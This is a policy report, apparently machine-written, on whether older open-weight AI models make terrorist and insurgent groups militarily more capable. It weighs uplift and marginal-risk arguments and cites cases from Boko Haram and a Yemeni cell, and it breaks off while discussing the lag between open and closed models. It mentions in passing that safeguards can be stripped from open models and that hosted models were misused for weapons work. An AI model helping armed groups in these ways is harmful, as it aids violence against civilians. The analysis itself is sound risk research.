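# Do older open AI models make armed non-state groups more capable?

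## The question and the terms it needs

Developers of open-weight AI models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Anyone with enough computing power can then run, modify and share the models. Closed models stay on their developers' servers, and customers can use them only through the developer's service. The most capable current models, known as the frontier, are mostly closed. The question is whether open-weight models one or two generations behind the best closed ones give meaningful military help to insurgent and terrorist groups.

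The question matters because nobody can withdraw a model once it has been published, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed one. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Less than three weeks later the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic thought the order rested on a minor problem, and it may have been right, but the government was able to have the models shut off within hours. Hosting sites can take down their copies of a published model, which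 puts off casual users, but the copies already on other people's machines stay there.

### Open-weight, closed and a generation behind

A model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it responds to a user's input. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone who has the weights can use the model without paying to train it. People often call the public release of weights "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that most developers withhold the training data and much of the code. Outsiders can therefore use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch, a limit that hardly matters to an armed group.

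The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, places AI models on a scale by how much access outsiders have to them. The most restricted models can be used only inside the company. Next come chat applications, then services that let customers send requests from their own software, and then services that let customers train the model further on the company's machines. All of these count as closed. A model counts as open once outsiders can download it, because the developer can then no longer see who uses it, turn anyone away or correct a fault in every copy at once. A company can open a closed model later, but it cannot reverse that decision.

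Companies that host open-weight models can keep some control over their use. Many people rent these models from a cloud service or a specialist host instead of running them on their own equipment. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that specialist hosts know which models their customers run and could do some of the monitoring. The largest models also need costly hardware and skilled staff. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Smaller models need much less hardware and skill. Özcan and colleagues found that, among the ten most downloaded open text models in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger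 than others. The model that a poor group can run on its own equipment may therefore be further behind the frontier than release dates suggest.

A generation is one major release step in a leading developer's line of models. The steps are uneven. In early 2025 OpenAI announced a closed model and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced an open-weight one of similar ability. Within months OpenAI and Anthropic had released much stronger closed models, and soon afterwards DeepSeek updated its own and nearly caught up. "Two generations behind" can therefore mean a few months or well over a year, so the phrase is of little use without release dates. Lag, a separate measure, is the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and an open-weight model matching it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put it at under a year on prominent tests.

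A model is also behind only relative to newer models. One that led the field eighteen months ago can still do everything it could do then, and the arrival of a better model does not make it less useful for tasks within its abilities. But an army or police force with newer tools may cancel an advantage that the older model once gave.

"AI" covers two different technologies in this debate. Large language models work mainly with text and computer code; they answer questions, summarise documents and write programs. Vision models recognise or follow objects in images. They come from an older line of work, are much smaller and need far less computing power. Discussions of generations and lag mostly concern language models. If a drone uses a vision model to keep its camera on a moving vehicle, that is evidence about vision models, not about whether a chatbot helped anyone build or fly the drone.

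### Uplift depends on the baseline

Uplift is the difference a model makes to what a person or group achieves, compared with the best alternative they already had. That alternative is the baseline. Written out:

uplift = outcome with the model − outcome with the baseline

Choosing what to subtract is harder than the subtraction itself, as a trial in British schools shows. In May and June 2025, the LearnLM Team at Google and the education company Eedi followed 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 through online mathematics exercises (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). A pupil who got the opening question of a unit wrong received one of three kinds of help: a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which an AI model drafted the messages and a human tutor checked each one. The pupil then tried the same question again. The researchers also recorded whether pupils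 could answer the first question on the next topic without help.

After the AI-drafted chat, 93.0% of pupils corrected their mistake and 66.2% got the next topic's opening question right. The uplift in percentage points depends on which other form of help stands in for the baseline:

| Baseline | Correcting the mistake | Opening question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 93.0 − 65.4 = 27.6 | 66.2 − 56.2 = 10.0 |
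| Human tutor | 93.0 − 91.2 = 1.8 | 66.2 − 60.7 = 5.5 |

The model adds 28 points for a child whose school has no tutors to offer, but only 2 for a child who already has one, and the small differences in the bottom row are within the trial's range of uncertainty. The benefit also depends on what is tested. The model's advantage over a hint is nearly two thirds smaller on a new topic than on a repeated question. The trial measured a model supervised by expert tutors, who passed about three quarters of its drafts with little or no change but rewrote others, often because the pupil was losing patience. A model alone with a beginner might do worse.

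Armed groups differ in the same way. A group trained by a foreign army's instructors is like the pupil with a tutor, while someone working alone from web searches is more like the pupil with the hint. Uplift can also be negative, if a model gives a confident wrong answer to someone who would have found the right one in a manual.

### Where the comparison comes from

The practice of judging open models by what they add comes largely from a paper that Kapoor and colleagues published in February 2024. Policymakers were then debating whether to restrict open releases, and much of the debate centered on demonstrations that a model could produce dangerous-looking information. Kapoor and colleagues objected that some of the same information was already on the public internet. They proposed assessing marginal risk, meaning how much an open model adds to the risk that closed models and older technology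 already pose.

Their framework has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, including the attacker and their resources; describes the risk that exists without open models; describes the existing defences; looks for evidence that open models add to the risk; asks how easily defenders could counter that added risk; and states the assumptions behind the analysis. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six studies could not show an added risk on their own, though being incomplete did not make them wrong. The gaps also helped explain why the debate had been so bad-tempered, since people on each side had been examining different steps.

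The framework can lead to alarming conclusions as well as reassuring ones. The marginal risk was low for the automated search for software flaws, though that judgment applies only to the models of early 2024. It was considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce and the defences were poor.

Uplift is the capability an attacker gains from a model, while marginal risk is the additional harm to society after defenders have responded. A group can therefore become more capable while the risk to its targets barely changes.

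Developers have since widely adopted the comparison, but critics have found a weakness in it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which one they mean. Suppose each new model raises a group's chance of success at some task by two percentage points. Each release looks harmless compared with its predecessor, but after ten releases the group's chance of success has risen by twenty points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Competition can make it worse. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, found that some companies' safety rules let them relax their precautions once a rival has released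 a similar model with weaker ones. For open-weight models in particular, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparison with earlier open-weight releases as a "slippery slope".

The objection is sound, but the later baseline is still useful. A developer can compare a new model with those already in circulation to see what one more release would add. Whether older open models have made armed groups more capable is a different question, and answering it requires comparing those models with what a group could use without them, such as web search, manuals, an experienced trainer or a sponsoring state.

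### Capability, willingness and effect

Much of the published evidence measures models' capabilities or refusals rather than uplift. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, and refusal tests count how often it declines harmful requests. Neither shows whether a group can do more in practice with the model's help. A model may be able to answer a harmful request but refuse, or it may comply and give a wrong answer. Even a correct answer may make no difference to a group that lacks money, materials or tacit knowledge, which is skill that comes from practice and that written instructions do not convey.

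Refusals by open-weight models are weak evidence of safety, since a determined user can remove the safeguards far more easily than on a closed model. Licences offer little more assurance. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work although the licence forbade it. What a capable and motivated group can get from an open-weight model therefore depends mostly on what the model can do. A poor score on a well-designed capability test is good evidence that the model would not help much with that task. A high score is weaker evidence that the model would help, because the test does not cover the steps between getting an answer and using it in combat.

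Field evidence is also incomplete, because developers can't see how people use open-weight models on private machines. A group could use one for months and leave no trace for outsiders to find. A lack of recorded use is therefore some evidence that groups aren't using these models, but weaker evidence than it would be for a closed model, whose developer can check its logs.

### What counts as military help, and for whom

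Military uplift here means a change in what a group can do by force. The group might strike from further away, hit its targets more often, plan and repeat attacks faster, or keep its people and equipment alive for longer against a stronger enemy. More of its members might also become able to do a task. If twenty ordinary fighters can do a job that once needed the group's only engineer, killing the engineer no longer stops the work. The change is meaningful when it is large enough that an opponent would have to respond to it. This definition excludes help with propaganda, which may do more for some groups than any weapon, because propaganda works by persuading audiences and judging it takes another kind of evidence.

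Armed non-state groups have little in common beyond not being a state's regular forces, so a finding about one kind of actor does not apply to another without further argument. Insurgents who hold territory, as the Islamic State did in Iraq and Syria and the Houthis do in Yemen, can run workshops, train recruits at leisure and learn from repeated failure. Groups with a state sponsor, which also include the Houthis, can ask for finished weapons and for people who know how to use them; Iran has supplied Hezbollah in Lebanon with both for decades. A clandestine cell has few members, little money and a strong reason to avoid noisy tests. A lone attacker may have nobody to ask. A model has more room to help actors with worse alternatives, but those with the worst alternatives are often the least able to turn good advice into a working capability.

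Ukrainian volunteers build and adapt drones alongside a state defending itself against invasion, and they are neither insurgents nor terrorists. Their work is relevant because it shows what civilians with little money can adapt from commercial technology, but they work openly and a friendly army tells them what worked.

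## The case that older open models already help armed groups

Four arguments support the view that older open-weight models already make armed groups more capable. They concern how much accuracy the groups need, the privacy of running a model on one's own machine, how small gains add up, and how few skilled people the groups have. None includes a documented attack that succeeded because of an older open model. Their proponents reason from what the groups want and what the models can do, so each argument depends on a premise about how armed groups work.

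### Crude tools for undefended targets

Brian Fishman, who used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups, writes in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026) that armies hesitate to use weapons that choose their own targets because the weapons may miss or hit the wrong people. An expensive weapon that fails wastes money the army could have spent on something else, and hitting the wrong people has political and moral consequences. Fishman thinks these problems restrain terrorists much less, because they often attack unprotected people and have long put up with inaccurate weapons.

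A group that needs less accuracy can manage with a weaker model. Fishman accepts that open models fall short of the best closed ones and may not change much on the front between Russia and Ukraine, where soldiers hide and use countermeasures. But he thinks a small open model running on a simple machine could be good enough for attacks on civilians, who do neither. If he is right, the lag behind the best models hardly matters to such a group, because a newer model would mostly add precision it doesn't need.

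He also draws a lesson from programming, where AI has made mediocre engineers good and let people who aren't engineers build things. He expects AI to do the same for violence at a distance, and thinks raising this "capability floor" matters as much as raising the ceiling.

The argument assumes that a model gives the group something a simpler weapon would not, which is less likely if the group tolerates crude results. A group that will settle for rough accuracy can often get it from a gun, a vehicle or a drone flown by hand. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke's study of how the Islamic State adopts technology, similarly argues that terrorists may find simple one-way attack drones more efficient than AI-assisted ones. Groups also differ in how much imprecision they accept, and Fishman himself notes that many limit their violence carefully. His argument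 applies better to a small cell attacking a crowd than to Hezbollah, which fights a well-defended army. His most concrete examples also involve vision models, so they provide little evidence about whether older chatbots help armed groups.

Fishman wrote most of the article in late 2024 and published it in March 2026. It is largely a forecast. He called autonomous force "still a work in progress" and expected attacks of this kind within a few years. He doesn't find the delay reassuring, because in 2007 he and his colleagues at West Point, the US military academy, wondered why al-Qaeda was neglecting social media, and three years later the group was well into adopting it. He discloses a commercial interest: he co-founded Cinder, which sells safety services to AI companies.

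### Private use and irreversible release

Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, agrees with sceptics that terrorists rarely use advanced technology and prefer tools that are cheap, simple, easy to get and easy to adapt. But he thinks an open-weight model with its safeguards removed fits that description almost perfectly. Its user needs no account, no company logs the questions, and no provider can cut off access. Hadley's organisation has also tested how readily models comply with terrorist requests, but this argument does not depend on the results.

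Privacy is especially valuable to people in hiding. Broekaert and Clarke cite a trade-off that Jacob Shapiro describes in *The Terrorists' Dilemma*. Security measures take time away from planning, but planning requires communication that the police can intercept. Someone who can ask a model on their own laptop may not need to send a message. Some Islamic State supporters already recommend locally run models for this reason.

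Release also cannot be undone, because an order like the one that shut down Fable 5 would not stop people from using copies of an open model they had already downloaded. The number of models available to armed groups therefore only grows, and a developer that misjudges a model's risks cannot withdraw it. A model that looked harmless on release may become more useful later, as people write better software to use with it. Recent open models have also been strong, trailing the best closed models by about four months on average since January 2026 when the best of each are compared, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that open models may carry a higher risk of misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks, partly because they cannot be recalled.

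The inability to recall a published model matters only if the model turns out to be dangerous and withdrawing it would have left the armed group with nothing as good. Once several comparable models are in circulation, being able to recall any one of them would help much less.

Hadley defends open publication for the lower costs and privacy it gives ordinary users, and for the independence it gives countries that will never have a leading AI company. He wants developers to try removing their own safeguards before release and to publish the results. If the safeguards are easy to remove and the model is highly capable, he would accept a restricted release or no release.

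One objection to the privacy argument is that running a strong model privately takes hardware and skill. Hadley regards this as a problem of logistics, since somebody could host a stripped model and offer it to anyone with an account. But that host could keep logs, hand them to the police or end the service. The privacy argument is therefore strongest for smaller models, some of which are quite good. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. Small models may lag further behind in ordinary use, because developers are more likely to tune them to particular tests. An organised group could easily afford the card, but it would still need someone to set up the model and notice when an answer was wrong.

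Another reply is that some violent actors don't seem to need the privacy of a private model. Anthropic (2026) reported that between December 2025 and August 2026 it had disrupted misuse of its hosted models in seven areas, including the development of conventional weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the report included cases tied to Iran and Yemen. Some of the people involved may have worked for states, but all of them were willing to use a service that an American company monitors.

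That evidence is skewed, though, because Anthropic can detect misuse only on its own service. Its reports would leave out anyone careful enough to use a private model. Anthropic also shut the operations down, which gives the people behind them a reason to switch to one.

### Small gains that multiply

Broekaert and Clarke, who criticize alarmism, conclude that AI makes the worst imaginable attacks more severe but only moderately worsens more likely scenarios, such as propaganda and operational planning. They found no proof that the uses of AI that Islamic State supporters discuss online had appeared in real attacks, but they think small gains in efficiency can compound into large effects over time.

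An older open model could do routine work for an armed group's members, leaving them more time for planning. Someone who would once have needed online coaching from an Islamic State operative might consult a chatbot instead. Better translation might bring in a few new supporters, which can matter to a group that needs few people for an attack. Groups also learn to use new technology over time. Broekaert and Clarke describe a pattern in which supporters try a technology first, often badly, and official outlets endorse it later. Extremists started with static websites, and much of their recruitment now depends on the internet.

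A hypothetical example shows how small gains could multiply. Suppose an operation has five independent stages, each with a 70% chance of success, and fails if any stage fails. Suppose too that a model raises the chance of success at a stage by five percentage points.

| Situation | Calculation | Chance that the operation succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.70⁵ | 17% |
| The model helps at all five stages | 0.75⁵ | 24% |
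| The model helps at two stages | 0.70³ × 0.75² | 19% |
| The model helps at all five, but a new defence cuts one stage to 50% | 0.75⁴ × 0.50 | 16% |

Increasing the chance of success at every stage by five percentage points raises the overall chance of success by about two fifths. The gain is much smaller if the model helps only with the stages that involve reading and writing, and a single good defence can eliminate it. The compounding argument therefore depends on models helping with most of what a group does and on defenders being slow to respond.

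In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian describe terrorism and counterterrorism as a continual cycle of adaptation. When the Provisional IRA used homemade bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, the British developed ways to inspect and disarm them remotely. Security services can now use AI to translate intercepted calls and search large amounts of data. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

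How well this answers the argument depends on the defender. A wealthy state's intelligence service can buy the new tools and hire people to use them, while a remote garrison in the Sahel may get neither. A group's gain is also real if a government has to spend heavily to offset it.

### Scarce engineers and analysts

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) argues that cost, more than secrecy, has protected many people and facilities from hostile intelligence work. Much of the information needed to find someone is free online or cheap to buy, but few organisations could pay analysts to go through it. Engineers who could write weapons software were also rare and expensive. If a model can do part of either job, a small group might attempt work that it previously had nobody to do.

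The researchers tested closed and open models on simulated tasks of both kinds. The open models were behind the frontier but could do some of the easier tasks, and the researchers concluded that models "well short of the frontier" would have military uses. They also thought the scores understated the danger, because a person working with a weaker model could correct some of its mistakes.

Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, reaches a similar view in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*. Brobst writes that technical incompetence and poor logistics are major reasons attacks fail, and that better access to information can ease both. Brobst thinks AI companies worry too much about weapons of mass destruction compared with the guns and explosives that terrorists actually use.

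This argument requires that a lack of skill was holding the groups back, and that a model can supply the skill they lacked. The Islamic State's experience in Mosul supports the first condition. Broekaert and Clarke recount that its vehicle bombs got worse towards the end of the battle in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers were dying. But some of the lost knowledge was tacit, built up by trial and error, and a model trained largely on text probably could not replace it. Anthropic acknowledges that shortages of materials will still hold many groups back. Its researchers tested the weapons software only in simulation and did not measure uplift directly.

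Anthropic also has a stake in how people judge open models, because it sells access to closed ones and may gain customers if companies or governments become wary of open ones. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say that scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, meaning safety rules that end up protecting the largest companies from competition, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter defending open-weight models in July 2026. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

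Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He conceded that keeping US businesses from using open models would shield American AI companies from competition, and said testing should settle whether open models are more dangerous. The signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that many open models run on. Anthropic's findings are also awkward for the company, since its own best models did better than the open ones at the tasks it warns about. Its commercial position is a good reason for someone with no model to sell to repeat the tests, though not a good reason to dismiss the existing ones.

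### What would refute the view

A controlled trial could undercut the argument about scarce skill if beginners with an older open model did no better at practical engineering tasks than beginners with a search engine and manuals, and if people with some technical training gained nothing from the model either. The other arguments would then have little support, at least for language models.

Evidence from inside the groups would test the argument from privacy. Captured computers or defectors' testimony might show that members had open models but gave up on them, or used them only for translation and propaganda. Hadley's argument would also be weaker if people banned by AI companies went back to manuals and human advisers without ever trying a private model.

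Fishman's forecast can be checked around the end of the decade. If groups have had cheap, capable open models for years by then and still choose guns, vehicles and drones flown by hand, their tolerance for imprecision did not create the opportunity he expected. The compounding argument would be seriously weakened if attacks became no more frequent or successful where groups were using these models and defences had not improved. Flat figures in a country that had spent heavily on new defences would not refute it, because the spending might have prevented a rise.

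## The case that the gain is small

Many terrorism specialists accept that armed groups use AI but doubt that it has made them much more dangerous. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin published the fullest recent statement of this view, *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, in the West Point journal *CTC Sentinel* in May 2026. They argue that generative AI makes some terrorist work faster and cheaper, but they find little evidence that it greatly improves what terrorists can do. They discuss generative AI in general, but their argument extends easily to older open-weight models. If the newest closed models add little, an older open one should add less, except for users who need its privacy.

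### What a tool lets its user do

The argument starts from the idea of an affordance, which the psychologist James J. Gibson defined as something an environment offers an animal. A tree can offer food, a lookout or an escape from predators. In technology, an affordance is an action that a tool makes possible for a particular user, whether or not the designer intended it. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA found a new use, in bombs, for a cheap Swiss gadget made to remind motorists when their parking ran out.

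An affordance can be hidden, when people do not readily notice it, or false, when the tool seems to offer something it does not. A chatbot that gives a fluent but wrong answer about a weapon has a false affordance, and a user who trusts the answer may end up worse off than one who never asked. Glazzard and colleagues also separate what a tool does in the physical world from what it does with information. A chatbot mostly helps with information, so somebody still has to do the physical work.

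### Nineteen criteria in three groups

Terrorists ignore most of the tools that could help them. To explain which ones they take up, Glazzard and colleagues combine two existing lists. Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman drew up nine criteria in 2007 for how attractive a method of attack is to terrorists, with initials that spell MURDEROUS. Audrey Kurth Cronin later listed ten features of the technologies most useful to violent groups and individuals. Glazzard and colleagues sort all nineteen into three categories:

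| Category | Clarke and Newman | Cronin |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what the technology can do, or seems able to do | Multi-purpose, removable, reliable | Multi-use, transportable, mature, customisable, concealable |
| Availability: how easily a terrorist can make use of it | Obtainable, undetectable, uncomplicated, safe | Commercially available, accessible, cheap, simple to use |
| Effect: what it achieves physically and in people's minds | Destructive, enjoyable | Effective |

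They admit that nobody has empirically tested and validated either list, and that some of the criteria are open to challenge. The lists also give no weights, so they do not show whether a group would prefer a cheap, unreliable tool or an expensive, reliable one. The lists help organise the evidence, but the conclusion has to come from the evidence.

Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism starts from much the same criteria but thinks an open-weight model without safeguards meets them. Glazzard and colleagues largely agree with him about availability but disagree about what a group gains once it has the model.

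### Faster work, but few new abilities

Generative AI is free or cheap, widespread and easy to use. The main exception Glazzard and colleagues raise is limited internet access. In 2025, only 13% of people in Chad and under 20% in Mozambique had access, and both countries face severe terrorist threats. This is a weak obstacle for an organised group, because it needs only a few connected members. A model that runs on a laptop needs no connection after the download.

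Glazzard and colleagues accept that a language model can help someone research a target faster and better than an official website or an encyclopedia would. But the model mostly makes better use of information that was already online. Terrorists have been able to study targets from their laptops for years, and drones can now give them detailed pictures of a site. Models also still invent facts. Glazzard and colleagues therefore count the model's help as a gain in efficiency.

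They acknowledge that this judgement rests on little research. They cite a systematic review that found 28 studies of AI and terrorism. Finding information is the use of AI most clearly relevant to planning an attack, but only one of the studies discussed how easier access to information benefits terrorists, and only in passing.

Glazzard and colleagues are more sceptical about new methods of attack. Terrorists do experiment, but usually with everyday objects and rarely at the edge of scientific knowledge. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s, and it has yet to show a serious ability to use them. Glazzard and colleagues found plenty of scenarios in which a model helps invent a new weapon, but little evidence of a workable way to turn a chatbot's answer into one.

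Much of their discussion of effects is about propaganda, which they expect will have trouble getting attention as machine-made content floods the internet. They may well be right, but the failure of a recruitment video is not evidence about whether a model can help fighters plan a raid.

### Earlier warnings and their cost

Glazzard and colleagues see the fear of AI-enabled terrorism as the latest in a series of fears about terrorism. In 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, told Parliament that terrorism and weapons of mass destruction together were an assault on "our way of life". In 2009 President Barack Obama warned that terrorists might attack with "a few key strokes on the computer". By May 2026 nobody had confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

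Attackers used knives and vehicles. The new technology that mattered most helped them broadcast their violence, and researchers who had studied livestreaming anticipated the threat better than those who had predicted catastrophic cyberattacks. Glazzard and colleagues conclude that terrorists quickly adopt new ways of communicating but still prefer to attack with whatever is cheap, easy and at hand.

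This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts of catastrophe, but a weaker reason to doubt the much smaller claim that AI could make ordinary attacks somewhat more effective. The cyber precedent may also be going out of date, because it relied on most terrorist groups lacking the skilled people that a serious attack required. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals and a political hacker who each ran campaigns against many victims, work that would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. They weren't terrorists, but their campaigns show that a lack of skilled people is becoming less of a barrier.

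Glazzard and colleagues use Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term "availability cascade" to explain why exaggerated fears spread. Someone voices a fear, others repeat it, and the repetition makes it seem more plausible. Officials then feel pressure to act on it. Fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction was one of the main public justifications for the Iraq war, and Glazzard and colleagues think a more realistic assessment might have led to more caution.

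Demonstrations with chatbots could feed such a cascade. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 report by the US Congress's audit office, describes covert tests in which common AI platforms produced viable attack plans. The tests show what the platforms will produce, but readers could easily mistake them for evidence of what terrorists are doing.

Reassuring beliefs can spread by repetition too. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who studies how terrorist groups use AI, points out that propaganda gets so much attention partly because researchers can see it online. If specialists mostly study what is visible, they may come to believe that there is little else. The idea of a cascade explains how people can come to believe more than the evidence supports, but not which side has done so.

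Glazzard and colleagues also object that guarding against AI-enabled terrorism takes scarce money and officials' attention away from other counterterrorism work. They think cyberattacks by hostile states and organised criminals could be more likely and more damaging. This objection is strongest against expensive measures that would be useless against other threats, and weaker against cheap precautions or defences that work however an attack was planned, such as better protection for public buildings.

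### Cautious groups and slow adoption

Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian explain in a July 2026 brief for CSIS why terrorists might be slow to gain from AI. Failed experiments waste scarce money and can expose a group to the police, and most groups have few scientists or engineers. The old methods also still work. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks over the previous decade. Even the September 11 attacks combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide terrorism.

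Byman and Subrahmanian expect the gain to be modest, because many attacks fail through stress, inexperience, bad logistics and other problems that better information cannot fix. A complex operation also needs money, practical experience and trust among the people involved. They do not assume that open models are weak or well guarded. They report that on 26 May 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted 368,944 text-generation models that anyone could download, and they suspect that the latest of these were not far behind the big companies' models.

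A case from India shows how hard it is to isolate a model's contribution. Investigators reportedly alleged that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi had used both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about explosives. The suspect's use of ChatGPT does not show how much it added to what the suspect could learn from the videos.

The brief quotes Glazzard and colleagues' article on the role of speculation in this debate, so it is not fully independent support for their view. But most of its reasoning is about how terrorist groups work and doesn't depend on the quotation.

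David Wells, a former head of research at the UN's counterterrorism directorate, wrote in September 2025 that terrorists were adopting generative AI slowly. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) described their use of it as "largely ad hoc and experimental". The Islamic State's Afghan branch used AI-generated news bulletins to claim attacks in March and May 2024, but the format never became standard. Wells also looked at three violent incidents in 2025 in which the attacker or suspect had used AI, in Las Vegas, New York and the Finnish town of Pirkkala. AI did not seem to have provided anything that would have been hard to get elsewhere in any of the three, and Wells was unsure whether at least two of them were terrorism.

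Wells contrasts terrorists' slow uptake of AI with its use in organised crime. Criminals quickly adopted the same tools for fraud, fake identity documents and hacking, and some bought models without safeguards. Many of the tools are free and easy to use, so a lack of money or skill seems an unlikely reason for terrorists to lag. He suggests that ideology may hold some terrorists back, and that others may be doing well enough with their existing methods.

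Wells also predicted that AI would appear in more terrorism cases simply because more people were using it. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) summarises research by Clara Broekaert and a co-author, Webber, who found that documented plots involving commercial AI tools had increased significantly during 2025. That increase fits Wells's prediction, but a real gain in capability could also produce it, so the number of plots alone does not establish whether AI made the plotters more capable.

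### What came out after May 2026

In July 2026, two months after Glazzard and colleagues' article, Juelich published a study based on interviews with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. The interviewees said its factions used AI to plan attacks and work on weapons. In September, Anthropic disclosed that a cell in northern Yemen had used its models instead of software engineers on rocket and missile projects. Glazzard and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to either.

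Their claims about adoption now look too confident. They wrote that many of the feared uses remained hypothetical, and in a note they cited an unpublished paper by Thomas Hegghammer, a scholar of jihadism, who observed that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI and who thought they had no operational need for it. Juelich's interviewees contradict that for at least one large movement. They described training sessions by foreign jihadists between 2023 and 2025, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. If the interviewees are right, an organised programme was already running when Wells described terrorists' use as mostly experimental. Wells relied on public cases, which did not yet include this one.

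The claim about capability has held up better. Juelich's study does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. The Next Web reported that the cell in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket and that the test appears to have failed. The cell's ambitions are hard to reconcile with a preference for cheap, simple tools, but they do not show that it gained a working weapon. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, so they are a poor guide to how common such projects are.

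In a podcast that September, Byman put the question to Juelich and to Tricia Bacon, a terrorism scholar at American University (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026, *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence*). Bacon called the change largely incremental, with improvements of 5% or 10%, perhaps 20%, in some activities of some groups. Those figures are her impression, and nobody has measured them. She thought the effect might be larger in new groups that build their methods around AI from the start.

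Juelich agreed that most of the gains so far were in efficiency, but thought people were defining "new capability" far too strictly. Her interviewees said AI played a crucial part in their faction learning to arm drones, a capability that was new to the faction, though not to warfare.

Glazzard and colleagues begin by asking what terrorists can do with generative AI that they could not do "yesterday", but when they turn to methods of attack, they look for one that nobody had discovered before. This weakens their argument, because a group can become much more dangerous by learning something that other groups already know. Uplift is a comparison with the group's own best alternative, so Juelich's standard is the right one. The size of the gain in her example is still uncertain, because the faction had also used the internet and received foreign help.

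In Somalia, AI seems so far to have helped al-Shabaab's enemies more than al-Shabaab. Bacon said the government has installed AI-assisted cameras in Mogadishu that track vehicles, which has made it much harder for the jihadist group to use car bombs there. American air strikes have also led the group to restrict its members' use of phones and the internet. The group is also trying to build a drone force, and Bacon doubts that any organisation can easily adopt two new technologies at once.

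### Insurgents who hold territory

Glazzard and colleagues write about terrorism, and some of their reasons apply poorly to insurgents who hold territory. These insurgents have less need for tools that are easy to hide, so some of the nineteen criteria no longer apply, while reliability and steady supply matter more. They also have less to fear from failed experiments because they have their own workshops.

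Small improvements are also worth more to a group that fights constantly. An insurgency that mounts 200 attacks a year and succeeds in half of them would have ten more successes a year if a model raised that number by a tenth. If a cell attempts only one attack in its lifetime, its enemies might never notice the same proportional gain. Byman and Subrahmanian make a similar exception to their own argument, writing that small improvements matter where a capable group already carries out many attacks.

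The doubts about weapons of mass destruction apply better to armed groups. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that groups with close ties to local people depend on those people for recruits, resources and legitimacy, and risk losing all three if they kill indiscriminately. Insurgents who govern territory usually have such ties. The risk of losing local support does little to discourage them from using a model to plan a better attack on an army base.

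Groups that hold territory also tend to be more capable without an AI model, because an established insurgency often has veterans, trainers or a state sponsor to ask. But outside help does not fill every gap. The cell in northern Yemen was still short of software engineers, whoever it was working for.

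## How far open models trail the best closed ones

Fishman thinks a model much weaker than the best ones is good enough for some attacks, while Glazzard and colleagues doubt that even the newest models add much. It is easier to measure the gap between open and closed models than to test either claim, and several organisations now publish estimates of that gap.

### Counting the months

To measure the lag, researchers take a score that a closed model reached and count the months until an open-weight model first matched it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) instead counts back from the day an open model's weights became public to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. By this method, Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026, was 95 days behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April.

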